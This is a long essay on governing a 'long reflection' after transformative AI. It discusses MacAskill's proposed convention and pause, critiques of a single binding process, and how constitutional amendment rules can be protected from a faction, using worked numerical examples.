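Suppose 30 of the 100 members take a treatment that greatly improves their reasoning and also weakens their attachment to their own families. They then vote to change the charter. They call this insight, though before the treatment they would have called it corruption. Asking whether they are better informed now cannot settle which view is right, because the treatment changed both what they know and what they care about.

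Institutions that want to preserve their values can consult a copy of the original mind, unchanged by experience, and treat strong disagreement as a sign of drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest this for AI systems, and say that an extreme institution might forbid any reasoning that could change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. A long reflection cannot use this test, because the test would flag the kind of change that the reflection exists to produce. If someone had talked Aristotle out of defending slavery, for example, his earlier self would have strongly disagreed with him.

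Founders could instead write a charter that voids any amendment passed through bribery, threats, false records or the votes of newly created members, and accepts any other, whatever its content. How an amendment passed is easier to judge than whether a new belief is wise. But a court would still have to decide what counts as a threat or a false record, and a majority that chose the judges could have its opponents' amendments thrown out.

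Advice is the hardest route to police. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, MacAskill expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems and to trust their advice on how to vote. At present, a handful of people inside AI companies set those systems' dispositions. He would like the systems to encourage users to reflect on their values and consider other people, without promoting one moral view. But if the members relied on such advisers for their moral reflection, an endorsed source of change could give the people who shaped the advisers influence that nobody had voted to give them.

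Even an honest adviser could weaken the assembly. If all 100 members followed one adviser that was right 55% of the time, the assembly would be right 55% of the time, instead of the 82% it could reach if equally accurate members judged independently. The charter could require several independent advisers, from makers who do not share a design, for an amendment to be valid.

MacAskill's own model is the convention that wrote the United States constitution. He reads it as fixing a process of deliberation that allowed for experiments, rather than any particular outcome. This is partly true, but the convention also shielded the slave trade. Founders who mean to entrench only a process can still entrench an outcome along with it, most easily when the people it harms have no part in writing the rules.

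### A convention and a one-month pause

MacAskill's essay promised further essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, which runs to April 2026, has no second essay with "viatopia" in its title, but it does include a January 2026 proposal for a global convention, the nearest thing to a first step. In *Idea*, the forum version, MacAskill (2026) calls it the intelligence explosion convention, after the rapid speed-up in progress he expects once AI systems can do AI research.

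The plan starts with a threshold for declaring that the explosion has begun. Experts would watch AI benchmarks, AI investment and economic statistics, and a panel would make the final decision. The threshold should come early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country is so far ahead that it can ignore the others' threats. It should come late enough that politicians can see what is coming and AI systems can help with the deliberation.

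The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month once the panel had ruled. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, the use of space resources, and the protection of democracy once human labour and human soldiers are obsolete. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models.

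These delegates would give advice, and the United States would probably make the decisions. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks a more equal arrangement would be much less feasible. He compares it to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the Americans wrote almost entirely. He thinks the UN came close to real global governance.

In the interview with Wiblin, recorded less than two weeks after the proposal appeared, he gave a reason to worry about this concession. He said that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance, all five would turn authoritarian only about once in 3,000 cases. A coalition that decided by majority vote would be more vulnerable, since at least three of the five would turn authoritarian in about 6% of cases. That would still be far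 below the 20% risk for a single country, unless the same technology or crisis threatened all five at once.

MacAskill raises several objections to the convention himself. One is that the League of Nations and the United Nations were weak, but he replies that narrower treaties, such as those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, have done better. Another is that the leading country might prefer to press ahead. He replies that a pause would lower the risk that rivals steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and that its politicians may fear an upheaval they cannot predict. These reasons to pause are plausible for a country whose lead is still insecure, so the timing of the threshold matters a lot.

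MacAskill's reply to another objection is less convincing. If the United States is about to become far stronger than everyone else, it could ignore the treaties soon after signing them. He answers that it might honour them anyway, or agree to make them enforceable, such as by developing AI jointly with other countries from then on. Only joint development would reassure someone worried about capture, because it changes who holds the power. He also concedes that the plan works best if the explosion takes months or a few years, and if the leader is more than a month ahead.

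MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to write substantive rules on all these matters now. One reason to do so is that the veil of uncertainty thins with every year of waiting. He still prefers to wait for better AI advice and a clearer view of the problems, and thinks that setting a date for the convention would encourage people to prepare drafts beforehand. He published the proposal as unfinished work and said he had no current plans to take it further.

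### Extending the pause

A month is very short for deciding what to do with the galaxy. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes lengthening it in steps. Leaders who pause for a month might decide that they need another month, then several more. A convention might likewise adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. He calls this the positive version of lock-in escape velocity. Each decision would be small enough to be politically possible, and people would make it with more information than anyone has today. A little reflection might also convince them that they need much more.

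The chance of reaching a long total through repeated votes depends on whether each extension is longer than the last. Starting with one month, ten periods that each last twice as long as the one before add up to 1,023 months, or about 85 years, and need nine votes to extend. If each vote has a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all nine pass is 91%. Reaching 85 years one month at a time takes 1,022 votes, and at the same 99% the chance that they all pass is about one in 29,000. Longer extensions would also be harder to pass, so 99% is generous for the later votes in the doubling schedule.

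The doubling length of each step also makes escape velocity dangerous. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's essay, notes that a series of constitutions that each last longer than the one before is a gradual slide into lock-in. He adds that the analogy hides a difference in motives. Rulers who want to stay in power keep wanting it, so each success helps the next, but people who deliberate may change their minds about deliberating. MacAskill answers that they will want to continue because reflecting will lead them to see its value.

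MacAskill's essay gives no historical case of this. Section 702 suggests a less hopeful pattern, since it lapsed after two short extensions. A pause would also be awkward to renew, because development resumes if the parties cannot agree to extend it. The company or country that expects to win the race can therefore demand concessions each time.

Both problems have partial remedies. The parties could agree at the start that the pause continues until a replacement comes into force, as Intelsat's interim agreements provided. To keep long extensions from entrenching officeholders, the charter could extend the reflection without extending terms of office. For example, the ban on launches might run for 80 years while the assembly still faced election every four years.

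Another commenter, OscarD, argues that people who want fast progress may treat a one-month pause as the start of a permanent one, and will be harder to win over if the pause's supporters announce that they hope to extend it. He does not recommend hiding that hope. A fixed maximum that only a larger majority could extend might reassure some opponents, although it would bring back the problem of an end date.

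### Claims in space

Delay is most valuable for steps that look minor when people take them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and raise hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. One of their examples is a race to grab resources beyond Earth. MacAskill hopes that his convention might restrict claims to those resources, even if it settled nothing else, because that would delay a point of lock-in.

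A ban on interstellar launches would probably come too late on its own. Suppose factories in space can build more factories, so that their number doubles every year. When a country's rivals open their first factory five years after it did, it has 32 times as many as they do, and it keeps that lead as long as both grow at the same rate. No single step is irreversible, but after a few years the rest of the assembly could correct the imbalance only by taking factories from a country strong enough to defend them.

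The leader in space may already be known. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast episode, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could use this lead to "pull up the ladder" and shut rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back, for example by jamming satellites or attacking launch sites. They also consider whether a lead in space could make up for falling behind China on Earth, which would give the United States a reason to refuse limits.

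The ignorance that let the five blocs agree on a ban is disappearing in this case, though uncertainty about the race on Earth may replace some of it. A workable rule would probably let countries use space resources under temporary licences but forbid permanent ownership, so that the leader could still profit now. The licences would also need to cap total capacity, because a country that became too powerful to evict could keep the resources after its licence expired.

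### Doubts about the waystation

David Mathers, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they are equally bad at it, he says, planning for viatopia gains nothing and could do harm. MacAskill uses comparisons with high ground and education to argue that people can often recognise a good intermediate state without knowing the destination. They probably can when many others have made the same journey, but no society has been through a transition to superintelligence. Some intermediate states have also been bad. The Bolsheviks justified their one-party state, which lasted about 70 years, as a stage on the way to a society that would need no state.

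Still, the two tasks are not equally hard. The case for some conditions, such as avoiding extinction and keeping elections, rests mainly on the claim that people make mistakes. The value of others, such as abundance and technological capability, depends on how a society uses them, and better technology could just as well help a faction take control. Mathers's doubt is therefore a reason to entrench only a few conditions.

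He also noticed that the conditions do not mention concentration of power or wealth. A month later, MacAskill told Wiblin that the distribution of power is a key question for viatopia and that power should be widely distributed. He called the opposite view "not an insane view", since a single strong power might get humanity through the danger if many groups could each destroy the world. But he thinks any one actor probably has the wrong moral outlook and would keep it even after reflecting. People who win total power have often been cruel, and they reflect less once they have no equals to push back.

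The deepest objection comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy. He challenges two of MacAskill's conditions, that people should reflect on their values and that better arguments should win. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, he says, and most lack both the mental capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well. He expects AI to make this worse, or at least not to improve it enough. He thinks people would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. He adds that people partly use moral views to compete for status, and that they rarely discuss this because admitting it lowers their status.

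If Dai is right, there is much less reason to keep options open. Suppose there are two possible futures, one worth 100 and one worth nothing, and the members would pick the better one half the time if they chose today. Choosing now is then worth 50 on average. If reflection raised their accuracy to 90%, waiting would be better as long as the chance of capture in the meantime was below 44%. If it raised their accuracy only to 55%, that chance would have to be below 9%.

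MacAskill's hopes are more modest than Dai's criticism might suggest. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a long reflection might be dangerous if past moral progress was luck, since another thousand years could undo it. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not a random walk, because good arguments are one of the forces that shape people's beliefs, though he called them "a weak force, unfortunately".

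A weak influence can matter if it has enough time. Suppose good arguments move opinion 0.1 units a year in the right direction, while everything else moves it randomly, typically by one unit a year. The chance that opinion has improved is 54% after one year, 62% after ten, 84% after 100 and 99.9% after 1,000. But Dai's remark about status suggests that the other influences may not be random. If they move opinion in the wrong direction by 0.2 units a year on average, the chance of improvement falls to 46% after one year and 0.1% after 1,000, so a longer reflection would make things worse.

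Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for the more hopeful possibility that institutions taking philosophy seriously might end up behaving very similarly even if they start out very different, for instance if there are moral facts to discover. The founders would then not need to know which arguments are better, as long as the members kept examining them.

Nobody can tell in advance which of these worlds the reflection would be in, but the members could look for signs. They could record their predictions about questions that later evidence will settle, and check whether the arguments that won their debates had led to better predictions. This would not measure moral insight directly, but if confident and popular members kept winning debates while their predictions kept failing, the assembly would have a reason to improve how it debates before making the final choice.

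## The case against a single binding process

An assembly can record its failed predictions and still ignore them. If it governs everyone, no rival exists to show that its debates could have gone better, and people who lose faith in it have nowhere else to go. Several writers therefore think the founders should not put humanity under one process.

### Stagnation and capture

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need far more control than its supporters admit. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that irreversible change is common. People's small choices influence one another, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that is extremely hard to undo. The spread of the car might be an example. Stopping all such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says this coordination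 would deserve the name "world government". Ord hopes to avoid a world government and would accept only the bare minimum of binding international rules. He warns that a single world state could lead to totalitarianism or lock in bad values.

Supporters can reply that a reflection needs to stop only what nobody could ever undo. People could give up cars, even at great expense. But with enough money and cooperation, people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so the founders would have to decide how expensive an act must be to undo before it is banned. Hanson's point is a good reason to avoid a general ban on "irreversible acts" like the one in the example charter. It is a much weaker objection to a ban on interstellar launches, because no amount of money would bring the craft back.

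Hanson also expects a reflection to change the people in it. After centuries of little but discussion, many would come to see a static world as ideal, and a small group could then veto any proposal to end the reflection. Stocker had already asked, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, why humanity would ever want to stop if it could spend 10,000 years on philosophy together. Suppose 4 of the assembly's 100 members start with this attitude, and one more adopts it every ten years. After 300 years there are 34 of them, enough to block the 67 votes needed to lift the ban. Lowering the threshold would remove their veto, but it would also help a faction that wants to launch too early.

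A world government might also make tyranny last longer. A writer for Econlib (2005) argues that totalitarian states survive only if they find loyal successors. While freer countries exist, such a state must either expose its future leaders to them, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system, or fall behind. A world state would not face this choice. Leaders who did not age, as MacAskill imagines, would not need successors. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

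These fears grow if governments become more competent. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself while pleasing its residents. Such a government might be very effective at preventing rivals while its culture drifted and its population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

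### Whether competition corrects errors

Hanson argues for competition by pointing to what happens to large systems without it. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he describes how each change to a big piece of software makes its parts depend more on one another, until further changes cost so much that the owners start over. Laws become tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Open industries and whole biospheres keep improving because new firms and species replace old ones, but nothing could replace a world government. Hanson later added a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states decayed with age. He presents all this as a question to investigate, and asks whether keeping the rules simple and independent of one another would be enough to prevent the rot.

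*Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that past governments were too weak to suppress competition between cultures, and that this competition kept cultures adapting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the related worry that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. Engineers find out when their ideas are wrong, so a society that built nothing new might lose the habit of checking its ideas.

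But competition corrects some errors much better than others. A community that misunderstands farming goes hungry, and then it learns or shrinks. Slavery, however, survived thousands of years of rivalry between states, since a community that enslaves people may prosper. Hanson uses "adaptive" roughly as biologists do, so he is claiming that competition favours cultures that survive and spread, whereas supporters of a long reflection want to know which cultures deserve to survive and spread.

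### Ordinary politics within limits

Other critics would keep markets and democracy. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that these institutions, suitably adapted, are the best ones for the far future. Voters do not need to know the best policy in advance, because they can remove a government when they notice things going badly and let the next one try something else.

Critics doubt that a long reflection would improve on ordinary liberal debate. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, and growth on that scale brings radical change. A reflection that had to prepare for this change before it arrived would have to block even modest growth. If it blocked nothing, it would be hard to distinguish from the debate that liberal societies have had for centuries. Supporters could instead ask a superintelligence to do millions of years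 of thinking in an hour. Society would then have to obey its verdict, which is illiberal, or treat it as one more opinion in public debate, where it might persuade hardly anyone.

The argument about growth works against a general freeze, but a ban on interstellar launches would leave a lot of room for growth. Humanity uses energy equal to roughly one part in twenty trillion of the sun's output. At 3% growth a year, its energy use would take about 1,000 years to match that output.

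A related view describes humans as "constitutional creatures" who have always argued about how to live together and changed their arrangements. Its supporters see a reflection as a continuation of ordinary politics, which people can hope to get better at, and they don't expect it to finish. Their utopia is a society that never stops renegotiating its rules, within limits that exclude atrocities and severe deprivation.

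They picture the path to it as a ridge with a steep drop on both sides. If the rules are too tight, people lose the freedom to revise them and society settles into a single permanent condition, while rules that are too loose allow renegotiation that can end in slavery or famine. They admit that the middle is harder to find than either extreme.

How far apart the limits should be depends partly on how long they have to last. Suppose policy on some question moves one point up or down at random each year. If there is a limit ten points away on either side, policy takes 100 years on average to reach one of them. If the limits are 100 points away, it takes 10,000 years. In a very long reflection, policy would reach a close limit many times, so the founders would need to be confident that they had put it in the right place.

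The people writing the rules may not have much time to become confident in them. Supporters of the constitutional view think AI is bringing on a "constitutional moment", in which people must rewrite basic rules faster than ordinary politics allows. Leaving the rules alone would not avoid the problem, because the same rules have different effects once technology has changed.

They also fear that AI will erode distributed power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, workers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do that work, the people who control them may need nobody's consent. Pessimists often compare a state that lives on AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Goldstein and Salib, who are less worried, answer that the comparison fits only if the state owns the source of the money and needs few people to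 collect it. If citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on its citizens. If one company owned every system, voters could tax it heavily or expropriate it. This is a good answer about revenue, but it assumes that a leader who loses an election still has to leave. Until now, losing leaders have left partly because soldiers and officials would not help them stay.

Ordinary politics would also need some entrenched rules. To stop anyone from winning elections by creating AI voters, Goldstein and Salib consider capping AIs' share of the vote, limiting how fast AIs may reproduce, and denying the vote to AIs built to obey a particular person. If these rules were ordinary laws, a majority that gained from the new voters could repeal them. Goldstein and Salib cite the US Bill of Rights as a model for putting some decisions beyond a majority's reach. The constitutional view would add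 its limits against atrocity, and probably a rule against concentrating control of armed force.

### Agreeing only about borders

People who cannot agree on what makes a good life might still agree to leave one another alone. Nozick's meta-utopia, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rests on that agreement and on each member's right to quit their community. In MacAskill's version, a "morally exploratory world", the best societies win out over time because people choose them.

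A right to leave protects people less the harder it is to leave. If moving would make a member 30 units worse off, her community can treat her up to 30 units worse than the best alternative would before she gains by leaving. The founders would therefore also have to entrench her right to be accepted by another community, to have the means to get there, and to have a chance to learn that it exists. Even then, the right to leave would do little for young children, or for minds designed never to want to leave.

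The framework also needs a ban on conquest, and someone has to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread over many planets with a hierarchy of federations, in which wider federations demand less of their members. The widest would require little beyond peaceful relations, but it would still be a common process.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wants to protect deliberation from competition, by which he means activities such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars. Competition rewards people for becoming whatever wins, while deliberation should let them become the people they want to be. People could pause competition while they deliberate, but the pause would have to cover any economic development that might give someone an advantage later, which Christiano thinks would be difficult. He would rather leave competition to AI systems that earned money for people and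 kept them safe while they worked out what they wanted. People would later tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gathered.

Suppose two groups each own half of the world's wealth. One concentrates on getting richer, and its wealth grows by 10% a year. The other spends its time on philosophy, and its wealth grows by 8%. After 100 years, the philosophers' share has fallen from 50% to about 14%. If AI systems can make the philosophers' wealth grow at 10% too, they keep their half however long they spend on philosophy.

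This works only if the AI systems reliably serve their owners. The founders would also have to entrench a ban on seizing other people's shares and some protection against manipulation. Christiano has no clean solution to manipulation, because people need to talk to one another to learn, and anyone they talk to can mislead them. He is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, because people might otherwise use AI to fix their present views permanently.

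Christiano acknowledges that with secure shares, a community that reasons badly would no longer lose influence to one that reasons well. Wei Dai thinks the resulting loss could be very large. In his view, the habits of argument that came out of the European Enlightenment spread mostly through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up, and nobody knows how to maintain them without such pressure. He guessed, without much evidence, that bad deliberation could waste more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano, also without much evidence, guessed about 20%, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and thought that competition might prevent perhaps half of those. On his numbers, losing competition would waste about 5% of the future's value.

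### Races and grabs

Those who favour a common process reply that without one, the fastest groups will decide the outcome while everyone else is still thinking. MacAskill sees little reason to expect that markets and rivalry between states would lead to anything close to the best result. Christiano estimates that a year's delay in settling space loses about a billionth of its value, so if everyone waited 10,000 years, the loss would be only about a thousandth of one per cent. But a group that waits alone may lose the nearby stars to others.

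Secure borders do not solve this problem. Separate communities are safest when defence is easier than attack, but MacAskill expects the first settlers to keep their stars under that same condition. A framework like Nozick's would therefore need every group able to launch settlers to accept, beforehand, a rule about who may settle where.

Goldstein and Salib would let the first arrivals claim space resources, ideally in medium-sized holdings, and rely on trade to redistribute them. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil, while the owner of a well-defended star system might not face any such government. Goldstein and Salib also argue that owners who want as much of the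 universe as possible could still gain by trading technology. Such trade would make all of them richer but need not change who holds the stars.

Suppose any society has a 20% chance, over 1,000 years, of sinking into a tyranny or stagnation that it cannot escape. A single world process then has a 20% chance of ending that way, while the chance that ten independent societies all do is about one in ten million. Now suppose each society also has a 20% chance of sending out a fleet and taking the nearby stars for good. The chance that this happens is 20% with a single process, but 89% with ten societies. Dividing humanity therefore lowers the risk of permanent tyranny or stagnation everywhere but raises the risk that one society seizes the stars. The better choice depends partly on facts, such as which danger is greater and how independent the societies are.

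The founders could compromise by letting communities govern themselves under a shared ban on conquest and interstellar launches. Hanson might accept part of this, since he allows that people could slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions. A faction would have less to capture than if one assembly governed everything, although whoever enforced the ban would still need great power.

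Evidence about how institutions age, or how easily settlers could defend a star, would not remove the disagreement about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by software copies of human brains. In a discussion of his objection, Hanson said he would prefer such a world, even without any constraints, to a reflection that never ended. He also said that such a world probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. Some of his critics would see it as a catastrophe.

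Goldstein and Salib also differ from MacAskill on values. They think liberal institutions can do well without much moral progress, since markets raise welfare even when the people in them are selfish. By welfare they mean people getting what they want, and they accept that lock-in would be more worrying on other theories. Anyone who thinks a whole society can want the wrong things, as Aristotle's did, has a reason to accept the drawbacks of a long reflection, and Goldstein and Salib do not share that reason.

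## Who protects the safeguards?

Every view so far, including the liberal one, depends on a few rules that a current majority cannot easily change. Each of these rules needs another rule that makes it hard to change, and a determined faction will try to change that second rule first.

In the example charter, the 67-vote amendment rule stops a faction with 51 seats from lifting the ban on irreversible acts. But a rule must also determine how many votes it takes to change the amendment rule itself. The philosopher Peter Suber describes two possibilities in *The Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*. Either the rules for changing the law govern their own change, or each needs a higher rule and the series never ends.

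### Repeal in two steps

Suppose the founders require 76 votes to lift the ban, but put that requirement in a clause that 67 members can amend. A faction with 67 seats could amend the clause to require only 51 votes, then lift the ban the same day. If the 67-vote rule is only an ordinary law, a faction with 51 seats could change that rule first, then amend the clause and lift the ban without anyone else's votes.

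Let *t*₀ be the number of votes that can change a rule, *t*₁ the number that can change the clause fixing *t*₀, *t*₂ the number that can change the clause fixing *t*₁, and so on. The real protection of the rule is

min(*t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂, …)

With 76, 67 and 51, the answer is 51, and raising the 76 to 90 would add nothing.

California's voters did something like this in 2000. School bond and tax measures needed approval from two thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that threshold through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55%. Barbera and Jackson report that the proposition passed with 53.4% of the vote, short of even the new threshold. Hungary's governing party used a similar method to remove an obstacle to adopting a new constitution.

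The obvious repair is to apply the protective clause to itself. Suber calls this self-entrenchment in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, and gives the example of a sentence that forbids changes to some rule and to the sentence itself. In the charter, the clause that requires 76 votes to lift the ban would also require 76 votes to change the clause.

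A faction can also change who votes instead of changing the clause. Suppose 51 members of a 100-seat body can create new seats by ordinary law. If the charter requires a fixed 67 votes, they need only 16 loyal newcomers. If it requires 67% of all seats, they need 49, because 100 votes out of 149 is just over 67%. The amendment formula has to cover every route to the same result, because the easiest route sets the real threshold.

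### A rule that covers itself

The simplest way to end the series is to apply the 67-vote rule to changes in the rule itself. Suppose 60 members want to lift the ban by first lowering the threshold to 60. Lowering it takes 67 votes, which they don't have, and if they had 67 they could lift the ban directly.

Barbera and Jackson show that this holds for any threshold. Once members know how they will vote on a proposal, a vote on the threshold under that same threshold cannot change the result. They mention a clause of this type in a convention's draft constitution for the European Union. It let the heads of government switch ministers from unanimity to a qualified majority, but only by a unanimous decision.

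This protection is weaker when members vote on the threshold long before the decision it will affect. In year 20, 67 members might lower the threshold to 51 to reform the membership rule faster, and in year 50 a faction with 51 seats might use the new threshold to lift the ban. Founders can reduce this danger by giving the ban its own threshold and requiring the same number of votes to change that threshold, so that nobody lowers it as a side effect of another reform.

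The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that a rule could not authorise its own replacement at all. Suber, in *Self-Application*, works from Ross's fullest statement of the puzzle, a 1969 article that treats an amendment as a logical inference. Suppose members of the assembly want to replace the 67-vote rule with a 76-vote rule, and 70 of them vote for it:

1. A change to the charter is valid if, and only if, it wins at least 67 votes.
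2. The change to a 76-vote rule won 70 votes.
3. Therefore the 76-vote rule is valid, so a change to the charter is valid if, and only if, it wins at least 76 votes.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, because an amendment with 70 votes is valid under line 1 and invalid under line 3. Valid reasoning from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them, so Ross concluded that the new rule could not get its authority from the old one.

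Most people reply that the two rules apply at different times, the old one until noon and the new one afterwards. Suber thinks this isn't enough, because the new rule gets its authority only from the old one. The old rule therefore has to be among the premises, and the contradiction returns.

Ross's own solution was an unwritten, unamendable rule above every constitution. It tells people to obey the authority established by the amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on forever. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, finds this comical. The only evidence for the rule is that Ross needs it to avoid a contradiction, and that need does not make the rule exist.

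Ross also claimed that a law that refers to itself is meaningless. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause forbidding changes to a whole section, itself included, also refers to other things, so readers can tell what it means. Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves, so it no longer applied to amendment clauses. Hart also doubted that passing a law is a deduction, so he did not see why a principle about deductions should limit it.

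Suber develops this doubt into an argument against Ross's whole account. If every valid law must follow from an earlier valid law, then each law needs an infinite chain of earlier laws. No law has one, so no law would be valid. If the chain instead starts with a few basic laws that need no earlier law, then everything that follows from them is already law, and no legislature can add anything new.

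Suber thinks the contradiction in self-amendment is real but has no legal effect, because law rests on acceptance by officials and the people they govern. He compares a constitution to a contract. The parties can scrap even a clause that forbids revocation, because the contract's authority came from their agreement and they have now agreed to something else. By his count, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and no court had struck down any of those changes. Probably nobody minded because the people affected never received contradictory orders on the same day.

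Acceptance ends the regress for lawyers, but it doesn't protect the rules as well as the founders want. Suber allows that people can accept a change after a rule has been broken, and that they can accept laws they have never heard of. If a faction declares the ban lifted with only 51 votes, it breaks the charter, but its decision still becomes law if officials comply and the public doesn't object. The 67-vote rule would also need continued acceptance from some 400 generations to last 10,000 years. If each generation has a 1-in-100 chance of dropping the rule, it has less than a 2% chance of surviving them all. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dropping it, the rule's chance of surviving is 67%.

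Members could also use a rule that covers itself to give up the power to amend. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power, and Suber applies the distinction to amendment. A "self-embracing" power can permanently limit or abolish itself, while a "continuing" power can do anything except that. If the assembly's power is self-embracing, 67 members in year 50 could make their own membership rule unamendable. A long reflection needs a continuing power, so the charter should forbid amendments that make any rule unamendable.

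The ban on such amendments would still let 67 members raise the threshold to 100, after which a single member could block every change. The charter could prevent this by requiring any change to a threshold to meet both the old threshold and the new one. Lowering 67 to 51 would take 67 votes, raising it to 76 would take 76, and raising it to 100 would take all 100. Ross would still find a contradiction, but every new threshold would have passed with at least as many votes as it requires for other changes.

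### A court at the top

Founders could also end the series with a clause that no vote can change, or with a court whose rulings are final. Either way, whoever interprets the text has the last decision, and even the amendment rule needs interpreting. Suppose an amendment needs 67 votes in a body of 100, and 34 members boycott the vote to block it. If the court rules that "67 votes" means 67% of the members present, 45 of the remaining 66 votes are enough, and a faction with 51 seats can rewrite the charter. On a nine-judge court, the faction would need five judges to agree instead of 16 more members.

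Courts can acquire this kind of power without anyone having granted it. Hart noticed that when judges settle a basic question nobody had foreseen, people often accept the judges' authority only afterwards, because the ruling worked. Suber quotes his summary, "all that succeeds is success". India's basic-structure doctrine seems to be an example, since no article of the constitution gave the court the power it claimed. A court could use authority gained this way to defend the charter or dismantle it.

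Much therefore depends on appointments. Suppose the nine judges serve for 18 years each, one leaves every two years, and 51 members choose the replacement. A faction that holds 51 seats for three four-year terms fills six places and controls the court. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning each election, and the elections are independent, its chance of winning any given three in a row is 1 in 125. A ten-year reflection is too short for three full terms. A 10,000-year one has 2,500 elections, and the faction should expect about 16 separate runs of three or more wins. Each run would give it years to make its control permanent.

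Requiring 67 votes for each appointment would prevent this but would let 34 members block appointments. As with expiring rules, the reversion point then matters. If judges leave when their terms end, the court would have no judges after 18 years without an appointment. If they stay on until someone replaces them, the members who like the present judges have a reason to stall.

The charter also has to fix the size of the court. Otherwise 51 members could add ten judges to the existing nine and so appoint a majority of the court within a day. Changing any of these rules would take 67 votes, and the court would interpret them. The judges would even decide disputes about whether they hold office lawfully, so a court with the final say needs people outside it who are willing to ignore a ruling that goes too far.

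### Rules that nobody able to change them wants to change

Founders could look for a rule that its users would not vote to change, instead of adding more protection. Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support to be adopted under the existing rule. A 67-vote rule is self-stable as long as no other threshold has the support of 67 members.

Barbera and Jackson assume that members choose a voting rule before they know what they will think of the proposals it will decide. Each member knows only the chance that she will favour a change. She scores 1 if the vote goes the way she turns out to want and 0 if it doesn't, so she prefers the rule most likely to give her the result she wants.

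Their smallest example has five voters. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change, voter 4 has a 3/8 chance, and voter 5, the most cautious, has a 3/16 chance. If the voters' opinions are independent, their chances of getting the result they want are as follows.

| Votes needed for a change | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Who would replace the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
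| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% | All five, with 2 |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% | Voters 4 and 5, with 3 |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% | Voters 1, 2 and 3, with 2 |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% | Voters 1 to 4, with 3 |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% | All five, with 4 |

No rule in the table is stable. When a change takes three votes, voters 1 to 3 can lower the requirement to two, and they gain a fifth of a percentage point by doing so. When a change takes two votes, voters 4 and 5 can raise the requirement to three, and they gain a great deal. The group could switch between the two rules forever.

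Barbera and Jackson prove that less than half of possible societies lack a self-stable rule, and that every society has one if its members agree to consider only thresholds above one half. If all members are equally likely to favour a change, they all prefer simple majority, and it is self-stable. This is true even of an assembly of conservatives who each have a 1% chance of wanting any change. Each member is as cautious as the others, so she is more likely to be on the larger side. With two kinds of member there is always at least one self-stable rule, though it may not be simple majority. With three kinds there may be none, as in the five-voter example.

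The result for like-minded members, that all 100 would vote to replace the example charter's 67-vote rule with a 51-vote one, assumes that losing a rule you want to keep is exactly as bad as keeping a rule you want to lose. Suppose instead that each member thinks losing a rule she wants to keep is *w* times as bad. If *k* of the 100 members favour a change, her chance of being one of them is *k*/100, so she wants the change to pass when *k*/100 is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). Her ideal threshold is 51 votes for *w* = 1, 67 for *w* = 2 and 76 for *w* = 3.

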